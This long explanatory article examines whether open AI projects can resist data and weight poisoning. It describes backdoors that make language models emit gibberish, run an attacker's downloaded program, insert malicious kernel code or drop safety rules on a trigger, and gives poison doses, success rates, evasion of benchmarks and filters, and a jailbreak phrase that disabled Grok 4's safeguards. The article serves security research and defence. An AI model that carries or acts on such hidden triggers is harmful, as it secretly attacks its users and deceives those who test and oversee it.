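# Can openly contributed AI models and datasets withstand deliberate poisoning?

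## What open AI projects accept from strangers

Open AI projects build machine-learning models in public and let anyone download, run and alter them. Many also accept contributions from outsiders, which can be training text, finished models, code or sometimes computing time. A project can rarely tell from a username whether a contributor means harm. Poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data, training updates or a model's learned parameters so that the resulting model misbehaves. It is an open question how well a project can resist poisoning while still accepting contributions from strangers.

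Most open models and datasets are shared through hubs, public sites where anyone can publish them. The largest hub is Hugging Face, where Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found 1.86 million models for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories, each a folder holding the files of one published model, on 28 February 2026. By late November there were 3,273,389, all of which Düzgün (2026) scanned for *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. Between those two dates the hub gained a net total of roughly 2,200 repositories a day, far more than any staff could review by hand.

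The owner of Hugging Face sets the upload rules for a very large part of the world's open models, and Nvidia, the chipmaker, has agreed to buy it. Huang (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, announced the $12.93 billion deal on 3 September in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. He put the hub's size at more than 500,000 datasets and 18 million users, besides the models, and promised that the platform would stay open to everyone. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, relays that the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a basic distribution point for AI. The sale still needed clearance from regulators as of 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

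### One model, from scraped text to a laptop

Suppose volunteers set out to build Wren, a small language model, which is a program that produces text. Wren will consist of code and weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes weights as "large tables of numbers". The code produces each word by doing multiplication and addition with those numbers. Wren's seven billion weights start out random, and everything it will be able to do comes from adjusting them.

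The group first gathers text scraped from the public web. Anyone who can publish a page, edit a wiki or post code in public can add to this text without ever contacting the group. Banerjee, who writes on AI integrity for the policy institute IAPS, points out that this route gives an attacker little precision, because outsiders can't control whether a planted page survives the filters, and later training may undo its effect. Whether a few planted pages can matter among billions has to be tested by experiment. Banerjee describes one case in which public text compromised a model by accident. Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, learned from posts on the social network X that were full of one security researcher's jailbreak prompts, which are texts that get a model to drop its safety rules. Afterwards, a single short phrase tied to that researcher could remove Grok's safeguards.

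Strangers also donate datasets. One uploads 40,000 questions and answers in Breton, which the group welcomes because there is little Breton on the web. The donor controls every line of the dataset. Wren's maintainers, the people with the right to accept changes to the project or publish its releases, decide whether to include it.

Wren's training script also installs dozens of other people's packages from a package registry, a public site such as PyPI or npm where software downloads the components it depends on. The maintainers of each package can change what runs on Wren's machines, and Wren's own maintainers may never have heard of them.

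The group then pretrains the model on all of the text. The model repeatedly predicts what comes next, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. Whoever runs the machines could change the weights directly. Normally the group runs them itself, but some projects spread the work over volunteers' computers, and each volunteer sends in training updates, which are lists of proposed changes to the weights.

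Fine-tuning is a shorter second round of training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, which include the Breton questions. It turns a program that only continues text into one that answers questions or writes code. Banerjee notes that most fine-tuning data at an AI company comes from private sources, so an attacker needs someone inside. A project that accepts this data from the public has no such barrier, and the set is small enough for one donor to supply a large part of it.

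Once the maintainers publish Wren's weights on the hub, they have little control over them. Other people fine-tune Wren further, merge it with other models by combining the weights, and make adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how the larger model behaves and are distributed separately from it. They also compress Wren through quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Using 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks its seven billion weights from 14 gigabytes to 3.5, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

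A real family of this sort began with Granite 3.1, a language model by IBM. Laufer and colleagues mapped the original and 146 descendants over five generations. IBM's model had eighteen direct descendants, five fine-tunes and thirteen compressed copies, and all the later generations came from just two of the fine-tunes. A flaw in either of those two could have passed to every model descended from it. The map is based on tags in each model's metadata, so any descendant without a tag would be missing.

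Many users never download the original model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied the hub's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Companies' share of downloads fell from about 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while unaffiliated users' share rose from 17% to 39%. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of downloads in the last year of the data. So the person who runs Wren may well have downloaded it from someone who had no part in training it and could have altered the weights before uploading them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) argues that such long supply chains make it easier for a single actor to slip in harmful behaviour and harder to work out afterwards who is responsible.

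### Three things people call "poisoned"

A "poisoned model" in a news story is often a file that runs malware. In May 2026 a repository appeared on Hugging Face that imitated an OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. The security company HiddenLayer reported in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) that the repository included a script that downloaded password-stealing software onto Windows machines. The page showed over 200,000 downloads in a day, though HiddenLayer thought someone had probably inflated the number. The victim had to start that script, but a model saved in pickle, a common Python format, can run arbitrary code as it loads. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, contrast pickle with formats such as SafeTensors that prevent this by design. They scanned 145,000 recently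 uploaded models on three platforms and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face.

Strictly speaking, this is malware rather than poisoning, since the model itself may work well. The harmful part consists of instructions that a person with the right training can read. However well an attacker disguises them, they have to do something on the machine that an observer can watch for.

A model's weights can also contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. For example, a version of Wren could write sound code but leave out a security check whenever the name of one particular bank occurs in the file it is working on. No malicious program runs on the user's computer, because the behaviour comes from the model's ordinary arithmetic on its weights. Converting the model file to SafeTensors would remove any code from it but leave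 the backdoor unchanged.

Opening the model's file does not reveal the backdoor, because the file contains billions of numbers and no line that stands for the bank. Testers can question the model instead, but they do not know what to ask. Microsoft found that an incomplete or garbled version of the trigger often works too, so testers do not have to find the exact trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared a range of detection methods on a benchmark of poisoned models. Some could flag a model as poisoned, but none reliably identified the backdoor itself.

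Poisoned data does nothing until someone trains on it. Training datasets are often too large to read in full or not available at all, although as text they should be the easiest of the three to check. A trillion tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure training text) is about 750 billion English words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute, without sleep, about 5,700 years. Large models train on several trillion tokens. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, reserves the term for AI models released with sufficiently detailed information about their training data. A model released without that information is called "open weight".

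Checking a small dataset line by line may also fail to catch poisoning. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it write out sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too, though the data contained no mention of owls. The effect requires teacher and student to share the same base model, but this is easy to arrange on an open hub, where everyone knows which base model a project starts from and can get a copy. In another experiment, 90 individually harmless biographical details led a model to adopt the persona of Hitler.

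After training, the distinction between the second and third kinds disappears. A project that trains on poisoned data ends up with poisoned weights, and someone who downloads only the weights cannot inspect the text that caused the problem.

### Putting numbers on attacks and checks

In a hypothetical case, a hub receives 1,000 adapters for Wren, 20 of which carry a backdoor, and scans them all.

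| | Scanner flags it | Scanner passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 backdoored adapters | 16 | 4 |
| 980 clean adapters | 49 | 931 |

Recall is the share of bad items that a check catches, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of good items that it wrongly flags, here 49 out of 980, or 5%. Even at these rates, 49 of the 65 flagged adapters are clean, so about three in four alarms are false. This share of false alarms is easily confused with the false-positive rate. Ali and Case are reporting the share of false alarms when they say that 84% of the models flagged by an earlier detection method were clean. A check can reach that figure while wrongly flagging only a few percent of good models.

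False alarms are a much bigger problem when bad models are rare. If the same scanner checked a million models and one in 2,500 were bad, it would catch 320 of the 400 bad ones and flag 49,980 good ones, or about 156 false alarms for each real find. One in 2,500 is close to the rate at which Ali and Case found malware among 105,000 new uploads to Hugging Face, though the rate for backdoored weights may be quite different. Someone would have to investigate every flagged model, or the people running the hub would learn to ignore the scanner.

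Attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the hidden behaviour appears. If testers give one of the backdoored adapters 200 prompts that contain the trigger, once each, and the behaviour appears in 180, the rate is 90%. The rate means little without the number of attempts per prompt. A backdoor that produces the behaviour one time in five scores 20% if testers try each prompt once, but about 89% if they try each prompt ten times and count any hit as a success (1 − 0.8¹⁰, assuming that the tries are independent).

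### What "withstand" can mean

A project can keep a bad contribution out, detect it, limit its effect, or undo it. A defence that does one of these may not help with the others.

Accepting weights only in the SafeTensors format protects Wren from code that runs on loading, even if nobody recognises the malware, but it does not stop backdoors in the weights themselves. Running Wren in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, limits the damage that malware in the file can do, but it offers no protection once the user copies faulty code from a backdoored model into a real program.

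People may download a malicious model before anyone detects it. One of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found gave an attacker remote control of the victim's machine. It had been on Hugging Face for three days and had been downloaded 108 times when they detected it.

Open projects differ most from companies that keep their weights private when a release has to be withdrawn. In April 2025 OpenAI found that an update had made its GPT-4o model flatter users, and it went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because that model's weights are public and downloaded over three million times a month, and there is no reliable way to stop people from using their copies. Malicious files are also hard to withdraw. After Hugging Face had disabled five harmful repositories in November 2026, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen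 auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the files, with the same digital fingerprint, still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models.

This kind of copying is routine. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 Hugging Face repositories connected with removing models' safety rules, of which 8,164 were compressed copies, compared with 3,471 originals. People circulate those models deliberately, but they could spread a backdoored Wren in the same way without knowing anything was wrong with it. Wren's maintainers could delete the Breton dataset in a second, but the weights trained on it would not change until someone paid to retrain them.

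## How little poisoning is enough

A few planted pages would hardly matter to Wren if their influence shrank as the rest of the training text grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that earlier pretraining experiments gave the attacker a fixed share of the text, for example 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so if attackers needed a fixed share, size would protect large models. A common guideline, known as Chinchilla-optimal, is 20 tokens for each weight, or 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion weights. An attacker who needed 0.1% of that would have to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

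Souly and colleagues, who work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether poisoning a model takes a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of its training data.

### 250 documents and some gibberish

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on the guideline amount of text, and trained the two smaller sizes again on half and on double that amount. The training sets ran from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. The team trained each combination three times with different random seeds, which set the random choices in training, for a total of 72 models.

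The backdoor was simple and fairly harmless. The model was meant to write gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text the rest of the time. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions. They used perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. They compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts, and counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

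The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The largest models were just as easy to poison as the smallest, even though they had trained on over twenty times as much clean text. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, roughly one in every 620,000 that the 13-billion-weight model trained on.

The team got a similar result with a second behaviour, switching from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from its halfway point and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the share. The attack needed more examples when many of them fell into the same batch, perhaps because a model needs several separate adjustments to its weights to learn the behaviour.

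The fine-tuning result matters most for Wren's Breton dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined how often the backdoor worked. They saw the same pattern with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public interface. They also cite earlier work by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned examples taught a model to treat chosen phrases as negative. In a donation of 40,000 questions and answers, 100 poisoned examples would be one in 400, and the 39,900 clean ones would give Wren little protection.

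Souly and colleagues acknowledge that none of this amounts to a complete attack. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the fine-tuning and safety training that normally follow. In the German experiment, more pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Anthropic also cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing faulty code.

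### A harmful command that survives later training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harmful behaviour through a whole training process in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They built command-line agents, which are models whose output runs as commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that program at any time, even long after the model's release.

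The team trained three models from scratch, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights (0.6B, 1.7B and 4B). Each trained on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. Each model then went through three stages of clean post-training. It first imitated good examples, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practised terminal tasks whose results a program could check. The imagined attacker could only add text to the pretraining data.

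Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of trigger. One was an ordinary type of file path, which might appear in the user's own request. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The table gives attack success rates after all post-training, averaged over three runs.

| Model | File path, any of 32 attempts | File path, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
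|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works, because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is fair for an agent with thousands of users, but the single-attempt rate is more relevant to one person making one request, and at 4B it is still about one in two. Results varied widely between runs, especially at 1.7B, where the 32-attempt rate for the file path ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

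Success also depended heavily on the prompt. If every prompt were equally likely to set off the rare-string backdoor in the 4B model, a 1.8% success rate per attempt would give a roughly 40% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. The measured rate was 10.5%, so a small group of prompts must account for most of the successes. Even a tester who knows the trigger would do better to spread 32 attempts across different prompts than to repeat a single prompt.

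The backdoor survived post-training on clean data. With the file path and 32 attempts, the 4B model's rate rose from 30.2% straight after pretraining to 92.0% after the first stage of post-training, then barely changed in the next two stages. Hu and colleagues think the early figure is low because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. Wren's maintainers could therefore test their pretrained model, find little, fine-tune it on clean data and end up with a backdoor that works far more often.

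Standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on five general tests, and the clean model scored 58.3%. After post-training, the poisoned models got the first part of a terminal command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. They got the whole command right 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean model. On ordinary terminal tasks without the trigger, the post-trained models never produced the harmful command. On copies of the rare-string test prompts with the trigger removed, they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts.

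The style of the poisoned text also mattered. Documents that imitated chat transcripts gave the 4B model a rate of only 3.2% with the file path and 32 attempts, compared with the 92.7% from documents that stated the rule in ordinary technical prose. A filter that looks for planted chat transcripts would miss the stronger version of this attack.

### Count or percentage?

The two experiments seem hard to reconcile. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents, while Hu and colleagues' main experiment used about 500,000, or 0.1% of the text, judging by the counts they give for smaller doses. Hu and colleagues also tested those smaller doses, but only once each because of the cost of computing. The next table shows the success rates for the rare string after post-training, where one success in 32 attempts was enough to count. Each model in the table was trained on an amount of text suited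 to its size.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6B, 15 billion tokens | 1.7B, 40 billion tokens | 4B, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | no run |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | no run | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With the file path as the trigger, 250 documents also failed to produce the harmful command at any of the three model sizes, and 2,500 failed in the two smaller models. So 250 documents, which were enough to reliably cause gibberish in a 13-billion-weight model, never produced the harmful command in a finished agent.

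Part of the gap comes from counting documents rather than tokens. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while Hu and colleagues' averaged about 200. Hu's 2,500 documents therefore held about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly's gibberish experiment. With roughly the same amount of poisoned text, Souly's team got a backdoor that worked at every model size, while Hu's team got one that worked at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, or on 0.07% of single attempts. At the single-attempt rate, an agent that encountered the trigger 10,000 times a day would still run the attacker's program about seven times a day.

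The remaining difference could come from the behaviour, which is more complex, or from post-training, which Souly and colleagues left out. They cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues in which a gibberish backdoor seemed to survive two stages of post-training. But that attacker controlled 0.1% of the text, so it is unclear whether a backdoor planted with 250 documents would survive too. The bottom row of the table also does not settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training text matters for harmful commands. If only the number mattered, the three models should have similar rates. If only the share mattered, the 0.6B model should have the highest rate, because 50,000 documents made up the largest part of its training text. Neither pattern appears, but single runs of this experiment vary so much that the row may be mostly noise.

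A near-constant number of poisoned examples is therefore well supported for simple behaviours measured during pretraining or right after fine-tuning. For a harmful action that must survive later training, the evidence so far is that an attacker needs far more poisoned text or must accept a backdoor that rarely works.

A project that screens its data should still plan for the number of poisoned documents an attacker might plant. Suppose that 100 poisoned documents are too few to do harm, as in the gibberish experiment, and that a filter misses poisoned documents at random. If an attacker plants 250, the filter has to catch 60% of them to leave only 100. It has to catch 96% if the attacker plants 2,500, and 99.6% if the attacker plants 25,000. Adding more clean text to the training set does not lower any of these percentages. Hu and colleagues likewise conclude that filters would need to catch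 nearly all poisoned documents.

### After pretraining

An attacker who can reach a later stage of training needs much less poisoning. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) examine this for coding agents, which write and run software on a user's behalf. They work on Microsoft's security research team and its AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. They warn that an attacker can run code on a victim's machine by poisoning either a dataset or a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights), and Wren is exposed to both kinds of attack.

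Publishing model weights gives an attacker more control than donating a dataset, because the attacker chooses all of the training data, can test the backdoor as often as necessary, and uploads the model only once it works. Someone who donates a dataset has to guess how the project will train on it and what other data the project will use.

Katie Paxton-Fear, a cyber security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, showed in July 2026 that she could poison an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100, according to *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026). The Taiwanese outlet TechNews, in *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), also reports that the attack left almost no trace. ThreatCluster, a security news aggregator, cites The Register in adding that she used ten training examples and that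 the backdoor let an attacker run code remotely. These are press reports, and the cost of an attack doesn't indicate how often the backdoor works.

*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, reports a success rate for a similar attack. AISLE's researcher used a single adapter to plant a backdoor in each of five open-weight models with different designs. When asked to change a file belonging to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the models included the malicious code in every output, not just in the best of 32 attempts. They behaved normally on every other task in the test. The trigger was the project that the file belonged to, much as in the example of Wren and the bank, so searching prompts for one odd string would not have found it.

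An attacker can even plant a backdoor without using training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how to add one to a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a network. The researchers also found that the most advanced AI agents could spot the unusual edits in their tests. A project that checks only datasets would miss such an attack, because there is no poisoned data to find.

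### Larger models, subtler behaviour and real attacks

Researchers have not tested pretraining poisoning on models as large as those that leading companies deploy. The largest model had 13 billion weights in the gibberish experiment and 4 billion in the agent experiment. Hu and colleagues note that frontier models are orders of magnitude larger, and expect them to be at least as vulnerable because success rose with size in every configuration they tried at 0.1% poisoning. That is a reasonable guess from three sizes, but commercial training differs in more than model size. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that emphasizes high-quality text, and nobody knows how this affects a backdoor.

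The behaviours were also crude. Hu and colleagues' agent learned to reproduce one fixed command. Their work does not show whether poisoned web text could teach a coding agent to insert subtle flaws suited to each program it edits, or to respond to a combination of circumstances instead of a piece of text. AISLE's backdoor responded to context, but its researcher fully controlled the fine-tuning, which someone who plants web pages cannot do.

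Researchers planted all of these backdoors in experiments on their own copies of models. There is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker using poisoned data to plant a backdoor in a widely used language model. The jailbreak phrase that Grok 4 picked up from public posts comes closest, but that was an accident. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because a backdoor could go unnoticed for a long time if it leaves benchmark scores unchanged and only the attacker knows the trigger.

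Companies that keep their weights private face part of the same problem. Anthropic acknowledges that its Claude models learn from public web text, including personal websites and blogs. Hu and colleagues' attack would apply to any developer who pretrains on such text. Because a closed company chooses its own fine-tuning data and distributes its own model, it mostly avoids the attack after pretraining, which takes fewer resources.

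People in the security industry disagree about whether openness increases the overall risk. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* warns that a model may inherit a hidden behaviour from a model it descends from, and that users might not think to look for it. *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, on the security blog flyingpenguin, replies that detection methods need access to the model, and that only open weights let any outsider audit it. A company can also replace a closed model without telling anyone, whereas a malicious fine-tune of an open model is a new file with a new digital fingerprint, so it doesn't affect anyone who keeps using the original release.

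The point about access is strong, but the fingerprint protects fewer people than it seems to. A large share of downloads come from groups that repackage other people's models, and their users never had the original file. The fingerprint also doesn't help if the original developers trained on poisoned text, because every genuine copy then contains the backdoor and still matches the fingerprint.

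## Deciding who may contribute

Wren's maintainers could try to keep poisoners out before examining anything they send. Software projects already restrict outsiders, mainly because AI has made code much faster to write than to review. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged on the site each month rose from about 25 million in January 2023 to over 90 million by June 2026. A project can now limit how many pull requests each outsider has open at once. It can also accept them only from approved collaborators, an option GitHub announced in February 2026 in *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*.

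The limit applies to each account, so someone with fifty accounts gets fifty times the allowance. Posing as many participants to gain influence is known as a Sybil attack. Permissionless projects, which anyone can join without approval or proof of identity, are especially vulnerable to it.

### Why messages can't prove that two people are different

Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a large group can't realistically prevent one attacker from posing as many members if its members know each other only through messages and no central authority vouches for them. This holds even if every message arrives, nobody can flood the network, and attackers can't break the cryptography. A digital signature can show that two messages came from the same key, but not that two keys belong to different people.

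The only direct way for two participants to prove that they are different is to complete a task that one of them couldn't complete alone. Douceur considers tests of computing power, storage and network capacity. An attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest computer that the group admits can pass as 50 participants. The group also has to test everyone at the same time, or an attacker can use the same computer to pass the tests one after another under any number of names.

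Having members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If a newcomer needs ten members to vouch for them, ten colluding attackers can bring in any number of fake members, and so can one attacker with the resources of eleven minimal computers. An attacker with a single weak computer can also gain extra identities if honest members run their tests at different times. In a group of 1,000 honest members, the attacker could approach 100 separate sets of ten, using a different name each time, and end up with 100 identities.

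A central authority is exempt from this result because it can use information from outside the network, such as a passport. Some systems implicitly rely on an authority. A system that identifies members by internet address, for example, depends on the organisations that allocate addresses, and Douceur warns that a change in their practices could undermine its security. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that each person gets only one identity. In practice, someone has to check people by hand or in person, and find and revoke stolen identities.

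### What each barrier costs a newcomer

Checking government identity documents makes fake members much harder to create. In *SybilGuard*, Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2008) accept this but doubt that users worldwide would all trust one authority, which would also be a single point of failure. They expect that requiring sensitive information or payment would scare many people away.

Proof of personhood is meant to establish that an account belongs to a distinct human, ideally without revealing which one. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) suggests it as one way for projects to recognise trustworthy contributors earlier, but leaves the design to future research. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, are a poor substitute. They show at most that some human was involved, and an attacker can repost them on another website for its visitors to solve. Douceur notes that methods of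 establishing identity online generally depend on some contact in the physical world, which takes newcomers time and may require travel.

Computing puzzles require no personal information. In Douceur's example, a newcomer must find an input that a hash function scrambles into a number ending in a set count of zeros. This takes many guesses, but anyone can check the answer in one step. The puzzles burden honest people with old laptops the most, while an attacker can rent faster machines.

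A money deposit doesn't depend on hardware, but $100 is a minor expense for some contributors and several weeks' income for others. Waiting periods are free and easy to run, but they delay an honest newcomer's urgent correction as long as they delay an attack, and an attacker can prepare by opening accounts months in advance.

### Letting members vouch for each other

Ghostty, an open-source terminal program, requires a maintainer to vouch for first-time contributors before they can submit code. After that, contributors can submit again without approval, according to *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026). Ghostty's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, has released a general tool for this. Each project using it decides who can vouch for newcomers or "denounce" bad users, according to his description, quoted in Willison's *Vouch* (2026). When only maintainers can vouch, they act as a small central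 authority, which avoids Douceur's problem with chains of vouchers. But someone who knows nobody in the project first has to get a maintainer's attention.

SybilGuard extends vouching to large networks without a central authority. It uses a map of relationships in which each link connects two people who know and trust each other. An attacker can create a million fake accounts and link them together, but must deceive a real person for each link to an honest member.

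To decide whether to accept a newcomer, a member's computer traces a long random route through the network and checks whether it crosses one that starts from the newcomer. Each computer forwards routes according to a fixed table, so routes that pass along the same link in the same direction merge. Routes from fake accounts must enter the honest part of the network through the attacker's few links, where they merge. The protocol accepts only one account for each position along a merged route, which limits how many fake accounts can get in. In a simulated network of a million honest members, each of the attacker's links let in about 2,000 fake accounts. That number grows roughly in proportion to √n × log n, where n is the number of honest members.

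*SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, reduced this to about 10 fake accounts per link, a number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of honest members. For fake accounts to outnumber a million honest members, the attacker would need nearly 100,000 links to honest people, compared with 500 under SybilGuard. Both methods assume that a fairly short random route can reach any part of the honest network. The team found that 10 to 20 steps were enough in three real social networks with up to nearly a million members.

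The links have to represent strong trust, such as that between colleagues or relatives. Following someone on a code hub takes one click, so a map built from follows would offer much less protection. Even with SybilLimit, an attacker who deceives one honest member can expect to get several accounts accepted, and needs only one account to donate a dataset.

### Reputation earned over time

A project could instead let everyone in but give newcomers little influence until they have done useful work. Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OpenCLAW-Nexus* on 1,000 machines from three cloud providers. Some of the machines jointly trained an image classifier, and the network voted on whether to accept each new version. Every machine started with a reputation of 0.5, which determined how much its updates and votes counted. After each round of training, at least three other machines checked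 whether a machine's update improved accuracy on a public set of test images, and the majority verdict counted as a success or a failure. A machine's reputation was roughly its share of successes, with each past result losing 5% of its weight every round.

Jia and colleagues then added 300 fake identities and measured how often the vote reached the right decision, which was to accept a new version only if it did better on the test images. Weighting votes by reputation gave the right decision 84.2% of the time, compared with 62.8% when each new identity had to solve a five-second puzzle before voting and 47.6% when votes depended on a fixed initial stake. Reputation also did better than giving every machine one vote. The puzzle was a low barrier, since one processor could solve 300 of them in 25 minutes.

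The starting score alone doesn't explain the advantage. Established honest machines scored above 0.85, so a newcomer's vote counted for more than half of theirs. At those scores, 300 fake identities would hold about 15% of the voting weight among 1,000 honest machines, compared with 23% under equal voting. The system also bars new identities from its most demanding votes for 100 cycles. This ban may provide much of the protection, but the experiment did not test it separately. The ban also applies to honest newcomers. Reputations took about 50 rounds to separate reliable machines from unreliable ones.

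These results come mostly from single runs on a task with known right answers. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that judging open-ended output, such as a language model's text, would need another method. A more serious weakness for Wren is that reputation depends on accuracy, so an attacker could get a good score with a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged. The team tested backdoor attacks separately, but measured the model's accuracy on clean images, not how often the backdoor worked.

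Attackers can also behave well until they have enough influence, a strategy that Jia and colleagues call reputation farming but did not analyse. Under their system's formula, a machine with a long perfect record would have to fail 14 rounds in a row before its reputation dropped below a newcomer's. The SybilGuard team had already warned that one attack can do damage that far outweighs the earlier good behaviour. The person who planted a backdoor in the compression tool xz spent years earning trust first.

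### Does splitting an update pay?

If a shared training project pays its contributors, someone might also use fake identities to collect extra money. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (Onobhayedo and Oamen, 2025) describes a system, not yet built, and argues that splitting one update among many identities would earn nothing extra there. The system would add up all the updates in a round and reward the part of the total that moves the model in a new direction. Splitting an update among 100 identities wouldn't change the total, so the reward pool would stay the same. Each identity would also need a deposit of at least $10 to $50, or $1,000 to $5,000 for 100 of them.

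The argument holds only if extra identities don't bring the attacker a larger share of the pool. But each contributor also receives a base reward, which an attacker with 100 identities could collect 100 times. Creating extra identities is unprofitable only when each one costs more than the base rewards it collects, and a refundable deposit may cost the attacker very little.

*Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system that pays every identity equally if it passes a quality threshold. With n honest participants and K fake ones, the attacker receives K/(n + K) of the pool. Among 20 honest participants, one fake identity would get about 5% and ten would get 33%. If pay instead depends on published quality scores, and the fake identities score 50 while honest participants average 75, ten would get 25%. Equal pay keeps the scores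 private but makes the fake identities more profitable, though ten earn more than one in either system.

Someone who wants to poison Wren may not care about the payment. When a project simply adds updates together, a harmful update has the same effect whether it comes from one account or is split across 100.

### What a $100 deposit buys

Suppose that Wren has 1,000 honest members with one vote each, and asks every new member for a $100 deposit.

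| Attacker's aim | Fake members needed | Total deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a third of all votes | 500 | $50,000 |
| Match the honest members' votes | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| Have one dataset considered | 1 | $100 |

The first row matters because many voting protocols for unreliable networks need at least two-thirds of participants to be honest. Raising the deposit to $1,000 would increase the cost of matching the honest vote to $1 million, but submitting a dataset would still cost only $1,000. Every honest newcomer would also have to pay $1,000.

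Sybil resistance protects decisions that combine many people's input, such as votes, averages of training updates and popularity rankings. It does little against a single harmful item that the project accepts. One donor could easily supply the 100 poisoned examples that were enough to poison a model in Wan and colleagues' fine-tuning work.

Deposits can still discourage repeated attempts if the project keeps the money whenever it catches a bad contribution, but the protection depends almost entirely on how well the project checks contributions. If the check catches 80% of poisoned datasets, and each attempt has the same independent chance of being caught, an attacker would lose four deposits on average, or $400, before getting a poisoned dataset through.

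A good reputation has the same limitation. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) argues that reputation can't fully replace evidence about a specific change, partly because a trusted contributor may now submit work written largely by AI. Maintainers need to know what the change does, where it came from and how it was tested.

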